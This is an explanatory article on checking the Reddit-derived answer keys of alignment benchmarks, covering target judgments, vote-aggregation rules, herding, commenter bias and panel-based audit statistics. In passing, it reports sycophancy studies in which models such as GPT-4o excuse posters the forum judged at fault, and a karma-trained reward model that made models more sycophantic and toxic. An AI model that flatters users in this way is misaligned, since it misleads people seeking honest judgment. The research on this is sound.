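# Validating Alignment Benchmarks Whose Answer Keys Come from Community Votes and Comments

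## What a community answer key is and what counts as an error in it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for testing AI models, and its answer key is the list of correct answers used to mark their responses. Benchmark builders can calculate the key for arithmetic questions, but not for questions about conduct, such as whether somebody treated a friend badly. For these, some builders have turned to online communities whose members already judge conduct in public. They use a record of what the community did, such as the votes, the top comment or a user's karma (Reddit's running tally of approval), as the correct answer. Such a record is a community proxy, because it takes the place of a direct judgment of the right answer.

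Many of these keys come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. One poster found no trash bin in a park and left their trash bags on a tree branch. The forum answered YTA, "you're the asshole", because the lack of bins was deliberate and visitors should take their trash home. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the same post to GPT-4o, which answered NTA, "not the asshole", and called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable". The researchers used the top comment on each post as a "proxy for ground truth", so GPT-4o's answer counted as an error. Across 2,000 posts with YTA in the key, the eight models tested made this error 42% of the time on average.

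Whether GPT-4o was wrong about the trash depends on what the top comment is meant to represent. The target judgment is the judgment the builders want the key to represent, and the key error rate is the share of items on which the key differs from it. This rate is undefined until someone specifies the target judgment. Evaluators can then estimate it with a reference panel, a group of independent judges who answer a sample of the items again to check the key.

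The forum has four verdicts, and most research merges them into two. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) combines YTA with "everyone sucks here" and NTA with "no assholes here". The merged verdicts, "at fault" and "not at fault", apply only to the poster. A quarrel in which both sides behaved badly therefore gets the same answer as one in which only the poster did.

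### Four targets for one key

The target closest to the answer key is what this community thinks. The two can still differ, because the forum's official verdict is the tag on its highest-scoring comment, which may not match what most members would say. A reference panel for this target would be a random sample of members.

The forum's voters are a different population from the wider public. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) note that 44% of Reddit's users are between 18 and 29. They also warn that the word "asshole" may prompt judgments of a person's character rather than of the act. In a follow-up, 510 people chosen to mirror the US census reported similar dilemmas in their own lives. The researchers also found that the forum's evaluations line up closely with moral judgments. The similarity of the dilemmas suggests that the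 forum covers topics the public also faces, but it is little evidence of whether the public would reach the same verdict on a given post.

Experts are a third possibility, but the builders have to say which experts. A park ranger knows what hanging trash does to wildlife, and a moral philosopher may be better at weighing good intentions against bad results, so the two could disagree about the bags on the branch.

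The last target is the morally right answer. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluators cannot reach moral ground truth outside extreme cases. They hold that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain complexity, and that different ways of combining a group's judgments give different results, with no neutral way to choose among them. A moral realist can reply that a fact may be hard to know and still be a fact, and that plenty of posts on the forum are not very hard. The evaluator would still need a way to measure what is right. No panel consists of people who have all the right answers, so anyone who picks this target has to recruit a group and argue that it is good at finding out what is right.

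A key can match the first target well and the others badly. If nearly every member of the forum thinks the trash poster was at fault, the key is correct as a record of the community. But "Carry it out" is a local custom, and a panel of residents in a city whose crews collect bags from the park every evening might well find the poster not at fault. The same entry would then be an error as a record of what that public thinks.

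Published work slides easily between these targets. In their survey of 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 compared the models with some reference standard, ranging from crowdworkers' labels to experts' judgments. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe the forum's verdict as a "human consensus". Fortune (2026), retelling the story of the park, wrote that "real people thought differently" from ChatGPT. Cheng, Lee and colleagues are more careful in the *Science* article's limitations section, where they warn that the Reddit baseline may reflect the norms and biases of one population. They also report that their main result holds when they use the judgments of online crowdworkers. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues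 (2025) add that they did not set out to define ideal model behaviour, which in effect gives up the fourth target.

### Disagreement is not yet error

A key can be correct about a post even when people disagree about it. If the key is meant to record the majority view and 52% of the target population find the poster not at fault, then "not at fault" is the correct entry, even though 48% reject it. Some researchers drop the single answer and score models against the whole distribution of judgments. A key can also be wrong when a thread is unanimous, if everyone in the thread shares a custom that the target population lacks.

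In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) show how easily one could confuse the two. They took 135 posts with 54,827 Reddit verdicts and recruited 2,159 adults from outside the forum to judge the same dilemmas. In one condition, participants gave a verdict and then saw how Reddit had split. Of those in the Reddit minority, 27.3% changed their verdict or lost confidence, compared with 7.9% of those in the majority and 15.9% overall. The main text does not give the size of the two groups, but these percentages imply that about 41% of first verdicts in that condition went against the Reddit majority.

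The 41% disagreement doesn't mean the key is terrible, because the researchers deliberately picked closely divided posts. In 105 of the 135 posts, the smaller side held between 30% and 50% of the Reddit verdicts, and in the other 30 it held less than 30%. Participants who split exactly as the commenters had would therefore have gone against the Reddit majority between 23% and 46% of the time. So 41% is compatible with a public whose majority agrees with Reddit's on every post. Measuring the key's error rate for that public would require enough outside judges on each post to see which way their majority fell.

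### Where variation in labels comes from

Survey researchers and psychologists have long treated a person's answer as a measurement, with a true value and several sources of error. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry this over to the people who label data for machine learning. They write the observed label as

Y = f(μ + δ, β, ρ, σ)

where μ is the reading of the item that people share and δ is one annotator's stable departure from it. The other three terms cover the difficulty of the item (β), the annotator's general tendencies (ρ) and passing noise such as tiredness (σ). The function f turns these into a probability for each possible label.

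Their examples come from a task in which two annotators decide whether a remark is offensive. Both judge "You're being ridiculous" consistently, but one has a lower threshold for offence (δ). Neither can settle on an answer for "Oh, that's just perfect" because it depends so much on context (β). Both believe sarcasm is offensive, but one regularly misses it in "Whatever you say, boss" (ρ). One annotator mislabels "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" once and gets it right the next time (σ). Only the first case is honest disagreement, since in the others an annotator fails to give a stable or faithful report of their own view.

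Chew and colleagues tested the scheme on 500 items from a language task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled each item and explained their choices, and two months later they reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. If any departure from the consensus counts as an error, the odds of error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items. The researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns themselves, so part of that difference is a product of the method. If only the labels that annotators later rejected as their own mistakes count, ambiguity was associated with slightly fewer errors, and nearly all the variation was between annotators. The researchers conclude that the task is closer to one where each annotator has their own truth than to one with a single shared truth.

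The evidence is more mixed than this conclusion suggests. In the review round, differences between items had a variance of 0.94, compared with 0.23 for particular pairs of annotators who understood each other well. The theory of individual truths depends most on these pairs, and with four annotators there were only 16 of them. Chew and colleagues themselves point out that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut.

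For a community key, the framework is mostly useful as a list of what the data cannot separate. Commenters on r/AmITheAsshole choose which posts to judge and do not return later to judge them again, so a thread does not show whether a harsh verdict came from a harsh commenter, a bad mood or a considered view about what people owe their in-laws. When the framework measures error against the annotators' consensus, it also misses any mistake they all share.

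### Random and systematic error

Random error shifts the key in different directions across posts. For example, if the same post went up again on a different day, a different comment might win. Systematic error shifts the key in the same direction whenever the same conditions recur. More votes tend to reduce random error, but a forum that is too hard on some type of poster will still be too hard on them however many people vote.

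The forum's verdicts show signs of leaning in particular directions. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found that users who describe themselves as male are more likely to be judged at fault than those who describe themselves as female. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) reports that bias between social groups predicts the judgments people express on the forum. Neither finding by itself establishes that the answer key contains errors, since men, for example, may post about worse behaviour. The gender gap is systematic error if the target judges would not produce it when reading the same posts.

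### An invented benchmark of 1,000 posts

In an example with invented figures, a benchmark has 1,000 posts, and its key labels 500 "at fault" and 500 "not at fault". The target judgment is the verdict that most adults in a wider public would reach after reading the post. It differs from the key on 100 of the "at fault" posts and 25 of the "not at fault" posts, so the key has 125 errors, an error rate of 12.5%. If the builders had named the forum's own majority as the target, the same key might have had an error rate close to zero.

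A confusion matrix is a table of how often a judge gives each answer for each true answer. With the key as the judge and the target judgment as the truth, the invented benchmark has this one:

| Invented figures | Key: at fault | Key: not at fault | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target: at fault | 400 | 25 | 425 |
| Target: not at fault | 100 | 475 | 575 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly at-fault posts that the key labels correctly, here 400 of 425, or 94%. Specificity is the same share for posts that are truly not at fault, here 475 of 575, or 83%, so the key wrongly labels about one in six of these posts "at fault". Both measures are calculated along the rows of the table. The columns show how often each kind of entry is correct, which is easily confused with sensitivity and specificity. An "at fault" entry is correct 80% of the time (400 of 500),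 and a "not at fault" entry is correct 95% of the time (475 of 500).

The overall error rate of 12.5% also depends on the mix of posts. In the 2021 study of the forum's comments, about 36% of the verdicts were on the at-fault side. If the invented benchmark had 360 posts keyed "at fault" and 640 keyed "not at fault", with the same reliability for each kind of entry, it would contain 104 errors (72 plus 32), a rate of 10.4%. If it contained only posts keyed "at fault", which is how Cheng and colleagues built the Reddit part of their *Science* study, the rate would be 20%.

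## How votes and comments are turned into an answer key

On r/AmITheAsshole, a poster asks a question in the title ("AITA for...") and then tells the story. Other users reply, and direct replies to the post, called top-level comments, can carry one of five tags. Four are the verdicts YTA, NTA, ESH ("everyone sucks here") and NAH ("no assholes here"), and the fifth, INFO, asks the poster for more detail. Readers vote on the comments, and each upvote adds a point while each downvote removes one. After 18 hours, a bot labels the post with the tag of the highest-scoring comment. This label, which Reddit calls a flair, is the official verdict. Nguyen and colleagues describe this process, citing the community's FAQ for the 18 hours.

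Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, describe the bot differently. They say it adds up the upvotes on all the comments carrying each tag and picks the tag with the largest total. They also say the forum's rules reserve downvotes for spam, harassment and off-topic comments. The two accounts can't both be right about the same period, and the two methods would produce opposite verdicts on some posts.

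Researchers who download these threads must also decide how to label posts without a valid flair and which posts to keep. Nguyen and colleagues collected 148,691 posts and about 18.5 million comments. For the 946 posts without a valid flair, they looked for a verdict in the highest-scoring comment, but found one for only 26. They then kept posts with at least 50 words, ten comments, one vote and one verdict, so an entry could in principle rest on a single tagged comment.

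The tags also need cleaning. In the 6,366 threads that Goglia and colleagues collected, about half the comments had no verdict. A few had a misspelled tag or several conflicting tags, and the bot ignores both. Goglia and colleagues used text patterns to recover the misspelled tags, so their count includes some people the bot left out.

### Three keys from one thread

Someone who has the whole thread can build at least three different keys from it. A top-comment key uses the tag of the highest-scoring comment. A comment-majority key counts how many commenters chose each side, and a vote-weighted key adds up the scores on each side. Here is an invented thread with 100 tagged comments:

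| Invented thread | Comments | Total score of those comments | Highest single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YTA | 30 | 1,400 | 900 |
| ESH | 10 | 300 | 120 |
| NTA | 50 | 1,500 | 600 |
| NAH | 10 | 100 | 40 |

The top comment has 900 points and the tag YTA, so the first key's answer is "at fault". Sixty commenters chose NTA or NAH and forty chose YTA or ESH, so the comment majority is "not at fault". The vote-weighted answer depends on when the builder merges the tags. If the builder merges them first, "at fault" wins by 1,700 points to 1,600. If the builder picks the winning tag first, as the bot does in Goglia and colleagues' account, NTA wins by 1,500 to 1,400 and the answer is "not at fault".

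The keys differ because they count different things. The comment majority covers only people who commented. Vote totals include readers who voted without commenting, but a reader can upvote ten comments and be counted ten times, and may upvote a comment for being funny. Using the top comment has another weakness because similar comments split votes. In the invented thread, fifty NTA comments share 1,500 points, while a single YTA comment has most of the YTA points.

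Researchers generally pick one rule and do not report how often another would have changed the verdict. A figure from Chen and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Across their 135 posts, the smaller side held 34% of the tagged comments on average. If the top comment were drawn at random from those comments, it would contradict the comment majority on 34% of the posts. The true rate for these posts is probably lower, because the side with more commenters usually has more voters too. It should be lower still on ordinary posts, since Chen and colleagues deliberately chose divided ones.

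A majority verdict is more reliable when more people have commented. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the people who might comment on a post would choose "not at fault". A single randomly chosen commenter would give the opposite verdict 40% of the time. If commenters judge independently, a majority of 11 would give it about 25% of the time, and a majority of 51 about 7%. Only 9,998 of the 102,998 posts that Chen and colleagues started from had 50 or more tagged comments, so a benchmark builder who requires that many would discard about nine in ten posts.

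### Who uses which key

In their sycophancy benchmark, Cheng, Yu and colleagues scored models against the top comment. Nguyen and colleagues used the flair instead, and Chen and colleagues counted comments. Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024) did the same as Chen and colleagues for 33,421 posts in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, and found that commenters blamed the poster in 22% of them.

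The at-fault share will tend to be higher among comments than among posts, because harshly judged posts draw more comments. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, posts with a YTA flair drew 107.6 comments on average, and posts with an NTA flair drew 79.4. A builder who wants a benchmark with the forum's natural mix of verdicts should take that mix from the posts.

In *BenSyc*, Noshin, Dip and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about the top comment. Their benchmark draws on six Reddit communities in Bangladesh and West Bengal, which are general and relationship forums rather than verdict forums like r/AmITheAsshole. They started with 11,840 posts and kept 1,078 where they found more than one moral standpoint. On each post they treated the most upvoted top-level comment as the "primary candidate" for the human consensus, and one author then identified the consensus. They then labelled whether that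 comment sided with the poster, and 54.1% did. Language models proposed these labels and people checked them.

Having a person look at the comment helps, because a joke can win the most votes without representing anybody's considered view. But only one author identified the consensus on each post, so nobody can calculate how often two readers would have picked the same comment. The human checks on the labels don't measure this either, because they begin after somebody has chosen the comment.

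A builder can also keep every verdict in a thread instead of reducing them to one answer. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) worked with about 364,000 verdicts on 21,000 posts and kept each one attached to the person who gave it. They wanted to predict how a particular commenter would judge a particular post. A builder can still calculate a majority from data in this form, but can't recover the individual verdicts from a flair.

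A single answer also leaves out how sure people were. Chen and colleagues found that 54% of the verdicts were on the at-fault side for a post by someone who had called a friend fat in return for being called a twig. Only 39% of those commenters sounded certain, compared with 90% of the commenters who found the poster not at fault. The answer key would list "at fault", the same entry it would give a thread where everyone was sure the poster was at fault.

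### Keys from pairs of comments and from karma

Most of Reddit has no verdict tags, but every comment has a score. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses these scores to build pairs. Each item contains a post with a question or request and two top-level comments, and the comment with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Because older comments have had longer to collect votes, the dataset includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was written later.

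This control is sensible and removes the head start, but it doesn't remove luck after posting, such as an early upvote that moves a comment up the page. It also doesn't show why people preferred the comment. The more popular answer to a cooking question may well be more useful, but the more popular answer about a quarrel with a sister-in-law may just be more critical of her.

Karma keys turn a comment's score into a label. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) took about 400,000 comments from 14,000 Reddit communities and labelled a comment "rewarding" if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's score. A comment with 40 points under a parent with 100 is rewarding, while one with 400 points under a parent with 2,000 is not. The ratio adjusts for audience size, which raw karma does not, but it also makes the label depend on how well the parent scored.

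Scott and Roberts trained a small language model to predict this label from the text of the conversation, and it was right 71% of the time on comments it had not seen. They then trained a second version that also received the name of the community and the time of posting, which raised the area under the curve (a measure of how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones) from 0.750 to 0.772. So karma partly reflects where and when somebody posted.

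Scott and Roberts used each version as a reward model, training other language models to produce answers it scored highly. The version with the extra information predicted karma better, but it gave worse results with Falcon 1B. It raised the sycophancy score from 0.482 to 0.593 and toxicity from 0.058 to 0.100, while the text-only version lowered them to 0.383 and 0.041. Scott and Roberts think the version with the extra information learned shortcuts, since knowing the community helps to predict karma but not to judge whether a reply is good. With Pythia 1B, that version led to more stereotyping than the text-only version but slightly less toxicity and sycophancy. Two small models are limited evidence, but the Falcon result is a good reason not to validate a karma key by how accurately a model can predict it.

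Karma may also reward the wrong thing. When Scott and Roberts trained six models on ordinary chat data with the text-only reward, all six became less truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They describe the loss as consistent across all conditions, but their own figures show that when the models were trained directly on Reddit conversations, the three Pythia models became more truthful and only the other three became less so.

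### Early votes and visible majorities

Later voters on Reddit can often see how earlier ones voted. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested the effect of this in a randomised experiment on a social news site. They took about 101,000 new comments, gave some a single fake upvote and others a fake downvote, and left the rest alone. A fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised the final score by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

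Because the fake votes were random, the difference can't be due to the quality of the comments. The effect is most relevant to top-comment keys, where a one-point lead decides the answer. But a 25% boost changes the key only if the best comments on the two sides have fairly close scores. In the invented thread above, it would raise the best NTA comment from 600 points to 750, still below the top comment's 900. The site in the experiment was not a forum for moral verdicts, so the size of the effect on r/AmITheAsshole could be quite different.

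Goglia and colleagues tested whether the flair influences the verdicts commenters write, which one might hope are harder to sway than votes. In 800 threads, they compared the last 50 comments before the flair appeared at 18 hours with the 50 before those, and then with the first 50 after it. The two earlier batches had nearly the same distributions of tags, differing by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The batches just before and just after the flair differed by 0.14 to 0.38.

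Most of this change came from people who stopped giving verdicts and only commented. Those who still gave one did not generally move towards the majority. After a YTA or NTA flair, newcomers chose the official verdict slightly more often than commenters just before them, and after an ESH or NAH flair they chose it less often. Goglia and colleagues describe the results as anti-conformity in their abstract, but their analysis around the 18-hour mark finds no collective movement in either direction, which seems the safer reading.

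Benchmark builders should count only comments from the first 18 hours, which excludes everyone who had seen the flair. This is easy because comments have timestamps, but it does not remove herding that began earlier. Goglia and colleagues found that disagreement within threads settles down about five hours after the discussion starts. The community's opinion may be stable by then, or the first commenters may have already set the tone. Comparing two batches of comments from shortly before the flair can't distinguish between these explanations.

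Chen and colleagues count comments rather than votes partly because votes can't be filtered this way after the fact. They explain that Reddit provides only the total score at the time of collection, so another team downloading the same thread later could not reproduce the count. They add that votes tend to be heavily skewed towards the majority or official verdict because of "social cascading effects". They give these reasons for using comments to measure how certain each side was, but they also used comment counts to measure how the verdicts split.

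### What a visible split does to a verdict

The most direct evidence about moral verdicts comes from Chen and colleagues' experiment with MORALMOMENTS, their dataset of 135 dilemmas. Participants, randomly assigned to one of four conditions, each read two randomly chosen dilemmas and gave a verdict and a confidence rating for both. One group saw how Reddit had split between "at fault" and "not at fault", another saw what share of the commenters on each side had sounded certain, and a third saw both. The control group saw nothing about other people's views and labelled the topic of the dilemma instead. Everyone then judged the dilemma again.

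The researchers called a response "weakened" if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it, and "strengthened" if the participant kept the verdict and became more confident. Only participants who had started below the top confidence rating could count as strengthened, so the two columns have different denominators:

| What participants saw | Weakened | Strengthened |
| --- | --- | --- |
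| Nothing about others (control) | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty on each side | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| The split | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Seeing the split tripled the rate of weakening, even though the split came with no arguments or new facts about the dilemma. Adding the certainty figures did not increase the effect. When participants saw both, those in the majority weakened 4.0% of the time if their own side was at least as certain as the other, and 11.7% of the time if it was less certain. For those in the minority, the rates were 18.1% and 20.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

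The group sizes confirm the earlier estimate that 41% of first verdicts, which participants gave before seeing anything about Reddit's views, went against Reddit's majority. Among the responses from people who then saw only the split, 633 began on the majority side and 439 on the minority side. The group that saw both kinds of information gives a second estimate of 43.9% (476 of 1,084).

Oversampling divided posts does not seem to explain these percentages fully. On the average post, 34% of Reddit verdicts were on the minority side, but the outsiders went against Reddit's majority 7 to 10 percentage points more often than that. The outsiders may have been more evenly divided than Reddit on most posts, or leaned the other way on some. Only the second possibility would put errors in a key meant to record the outsiders' majority view.

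The experiment also gives a rough estimate of how much a visible tally could shift the votes in a thread. People who saw only the vote split weakened their judgments much more often if they were in the minority. If every weakened response had reversed the verdict, the Reddit majority's share would have risen from 59% to about 66%. The real shift was probably smaller, because some of these participants only lost confidence.

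A shift of this kind exaggerates a majority without changing which side has it, so a key with one answer per post would stay the same. But if the first dozen commenters happen to lean the wrong way, later ones may follow them and create a large majority for the wrong answer. More comments then do less to correct the error than the calculation for 11 and 51 independent commenters would suggest. The same dependence is a problem for statistical models that assume commenters judge independently.

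### Who comments, and on whose posts

Commenters on r/AmITheAsshole are self-selected, and a small share of them gives a large share of the verdicts. In the data that Plepi and colleagues used, about 13,000 of the 104,000 commenters, or an eighth, had given more than five verdicts, and together they gave 58% of all verdicts. If one of these frequent commenters is unusually harsh, their harsh verdicts appear in many threads.

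*Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy in the r/AmITheAsshole* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2026) gives some evidence of who comments on the forum. Posters often state their age and gender in shorthand such as "F29", and the researchers linked these details to comments the same people had left on other posts. Women wrote 81% of the 126,716 comments in the final dataset, and the median year of birth among users with known details was 1998. These figures may not hold for the forum as a whole, since about 70% of its users had only ever commented and so had never described themselves in a post.

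The make-up of the forum affects the key only if different groups judge differently. Hou and colleagues found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to find a poster not at fault if they shared the poster's gender. Their model controlled for the post's topic, length and score, and for each gender's general leniency. The effect grew to 5.4 points when the commenter shared the poster's gender but not that of the other person in the quarrel. Age had a smaller effect. Removing the age gap between a 30-year-old commenter and a 20-year-old poster would add about one point.

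If 81% of commenters are women, a woman who posts shares her gender with 81% of them and a man with 19%. Multiplying this 62-point difference by the 3.18% effect gives her an advantage of about two percentage points in the share of "not at fault" comments. That would change the majority only in threads that are almost evenly split. It is a bias if the key is meant to reflect the judgment of a balanced public, but it could account for only a few errors in a typical key.

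It is also far too small to explain the forum's gender gap. Betti and colleagues found that the odds of an at-fault verdict were 2.2 times as high for men as for women. To find out why, they used language models to pair posts by men with similar posts by women, also matching on topic and age. Across 699 pairs, men were still 6 percentage points more likely to get an at-fault verdict. Human raters then checked a sample of the pairs. The gap was 3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the pairs they judged similar and 30 points in the pairs they judged dissimilar.

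Betti and colleagues conclude that the forum is not biased by gender, apart from a small effect in stories about friendship and relationships. The claim of no wider bias is a little too strong, because the confidence interval for the similar pairs runs from 10 points in men's favour to 16 points against them, so the study could not have detected a bias of two points. The results do suggest that most of the gap comes from the situations men post about. A builder who adjusted the key until men and women received at-fault verdicts equally often would probably add errors to it.

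## Measuring key error with a second, independent set of judges

The most direct way to check a community answer key is with a reference panel. Auditing a few hundred items can give a usable estimate of the key's error rate if the auditor samples the items properly and picks judges who suit the target.

### Setting up the audit

The auditor first writes down the target judgment as a question the panel can answer. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) shows what can go wrong without this step. The project used a simple rule to label pauses in Tamil phone calls by whether the speaker had finished. A pause was "finished" if the other person spoke next and "unfinished" if it fell inside one segment of the transcript. A listener then judged 197 clips without seeing the labels, and agreed with 95.9% of the "finished" labels but only 44.4% of the "unfinished" ones. The listener was judging whether the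 sentence was complete, while the rule for "unfinished" tracked whether the speaker kept talking, which people often do after completing a sentence.

Overall agreement was 70.1%, but agreement on one kind of label was below 50%. To detect such differences, auditors should sample separately within each keyed answer. For a key built from r/AmITheAsshole, they would draw one random sample from the posts keyed "at fault" and another from those keyed "not at fault".

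The panel should see the post but not the flair, comments or votes. Chen and colleagues found that people are more likely to change or doubt their verdict when they can see how Reddit users were split. An audit that reveals the key would therefore pull the panel towards it and make the key look more accurate than it is.

Each post also needs several judges, because a majority verdict is more reliable than one person's. For example, if the public split 80 to 20 on a post, a majority of five judges would give the minority verdict about 6% of the time. With a 60 to 40 split, that would happen about 32% of the time. Auditors can add judges to closely split posts, using a rule they set in advance, or report those posts as undecided.

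Spreading the posts over many panellists also keeps one harsh panellist from affecting the whole audit. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters per item a reliable statistical test needs. On a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 when the analysis accounted for separate groups of raters working on separate batches.

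A panel like this is affordable. Chen and colleagues paid participants £1.95 each to judge two dilemmas and fill in some questionnaires. The median participant took 14 minutes. At that rate, five judgments on each of 200 posts would cost about £975 and take about 120 hours of participants' time.

### Working out the error rate

The invented benchmark has 500 posts keyed "at fault" and 500 keyed "not at fault". Suppose an auditor draws 100 from each half, and the panel's majority rejects 20 of the "at fault" keys and 5 of the "not at fault" keys (all figures invented). The estimated error rates are 20% and 5%. Each half is 50% of the benchmark, so the overall estimate is

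0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5%

A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the variance of this kind of estimate. If w is a group's share of the benchmark, p its observed error rate and n the number of items checked, each group contributes approximately

w² × p(1 − p) / n

For the invented audit, the two contributions are 0.25 × 0.16/100 and 0.25 × 0.0475/100, which add up to 0.00052. The square root is 2.28 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points, so the key error rate is probably between 8% and 17%.

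The full formula from Choi and colleagues also multiplies each contribution by 1 − n/N, where N is the size of the group. Checking a fifth of a fixed set leaves less uncertainty about the whole set, so this factor narrows the interval in the invented example to about ±4.0 points. An auditor who cares only about these 1,000 posts can use the narrower interval, but one who treats them as a sample of what the same procedure would produce needs the wider one.

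The estimates for the two halves are less precise than the overall figure. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from 13% to 29% for 20 rejections in 100 and from 2% to 11% for 5 in 100.

These error rates are conditional on the key, whereas sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true answer. To calculate those, the auditor first has to scale the sample up to the whole benchmark. The 20% and 5% error rates become an estimated 100 and 25 wrong keys. These counts reproduce the invented benchmark's confusion matrix, with a sensitivity of 94.1% (400 of 425) and a specificity of 82.6% (475 of 575).

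The scaling matters most when the two keyed groups differ in size. If the invented benchmark had 360 posts keyed "at fault" and 640 keyed "not at fault", the same audit results would give a sensitivity of 90.0% (288 of 320) and a specificity of 89.4% (608 of 680). Calculating them directly from the 200 sampled posts would still wrongly give 94.1% and 82.6%.

Sensitivity also depends heavily on the small number of rejected "not at fault" keys. In the original benchmark, sensitivity would be 98% if the error rate for "not at fault" entries were 2% instead of 5%, and 88% if it were 11%. Any model scores corrected using the audit should include this uncertainty.

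### How many posts to check

Halving the interval takes about four times as many posts when the sample is a small part of the benchmark. In the invented benchmark, the correction for a fixed set reduces the number needed, and checking 250 posts from each half would narrow the interval to ±2 points. That is half the benchmark, so at this size it might be simpler to have the panel judge every post.

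The auditor can also choose how to divide the checks between groups. Choi and colleagues tested this by simulating audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 checks, giving every group the same number produced a typical error of 4.56 points, and sampling in proportion to group size cut it to 2.46. Equal numbers did badly because a few groups contained most of the answers. The choice hardly matters with only two groups of similar size. The best split for the invented benchmark would be about 129 "at fault" and 71 "not at fault" posts, because the verdicts on the "at fault" keys vary more, but this would only narrow the interval from ±4.5 to ±4.3 points.

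A better method can avoid more expert checks when the dataset is larger. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) audited 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya and asked how many an expert would have to check to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points. The usual approximate interval needed 1,481 checks, but that calculation used the true variance, which a real auditor wouldn't know. Serfling's interval, which has a guarantee for any sample size, needed 4,154. Their own method, which also has a guarantee, typically needed 603.

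Their method uses the labels checked so far to predict where errors are likely, and has the expert check large, uncertain groups more often. It then weights each result by the inverse of the chance of picking that record, so that checking some groups more often does not bias the estimate. It also lets the auditor look at the results after every check and stop once the interval is narrow enough. The ±4.5 points in the invented example would not be valid if the auditor stopped this way, because the formula assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance.

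The method could save fewer checks on a community key. In the Kenyan data, errors clustered by camera station, which gave the method a pattern to learn. On two of the other three datasets Lin and colleagues tried, the usual approximate interval needed fewer checks than theirs.

### When the panel is wrong too

So far the panel's majority has stood in for the target judgment, but panels make mistakes. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, separates three properties that are often confused: whether the reference is independent of what it checks, whether it is accurate, and whether it measures the intended thing. A panel that has never seen the thread is independent of it, but could still be inaccurate if its members skim the posts. Even if they read carefully, they could measure the wrong thing by judging whether the poster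 seems like a nice person instead of whether the poster was at fault.

Researchers often report agreement statistics as evidence that a panel is good. Cohen's kappa compares two judges, and is defined as

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each gave the same mix of answers but assigned them to posts at random. In the invented audit, the panel agrees with the key on 87.5% of the posts. Half of the key's answers are "at fault", so chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.875 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.75. For larger panels, Fleiss' kappa takes the share of pairs of judges who agree on each post, averages it over posts, and corrects for chance in the same way.

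Kappa can help show whether panellists understood the question the same way, but it is hard to compare across datasets. If two judges agree on 85% of posts and each finds half the posters at fault, kappa is 0.70. If each finds only 10% at fault, the same 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.17. A low kappa can also come from posts that divide the public, in which case a panel with high agreement would not represent the public well.

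A high kappa also doesn't show that the panel is right, because its members may agree on the same mistake. Even experts can disagree. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in work with satellite images.

If the panel's mistakes have nothing to do with the key's, they usually make the key look worse than it is. Let e be the true key error rate and q the rate at which the panel's majority is wrong. With two possible answers, the panel and the key disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the measured error rate is

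m = e(1 − q) + (1 − e)q

If the true error rate e were 12.5% and the panel were wrong on 5% of posts, the audit would measure 16.25%. The auditor can recover e from the measured rate m and the panel's error rate q as (m − q)/(1 − 2q). If the audit had measured 12.5% with the same panel, the true rate would be about 8.3%. This is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction from medical screening. Choi and colleagues give the general version, which allows different rates for missed errors and false alarms. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* makes a similar correction using kappa among expert readers, and reports that sensitivity and specificity are both underestimated without it.

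A bias shared by the panel and the community has the opposite effect. Suppose the panellists grew up with the same customs as the forum's users, so they repeat 60 of the 125 mistakes in the invented key, and they make no other mistakes. A complete audit would then find only 65 errors, a rate of 6.5%. Hiring more panellists from the same background would not help, and kappa among them might still be high.

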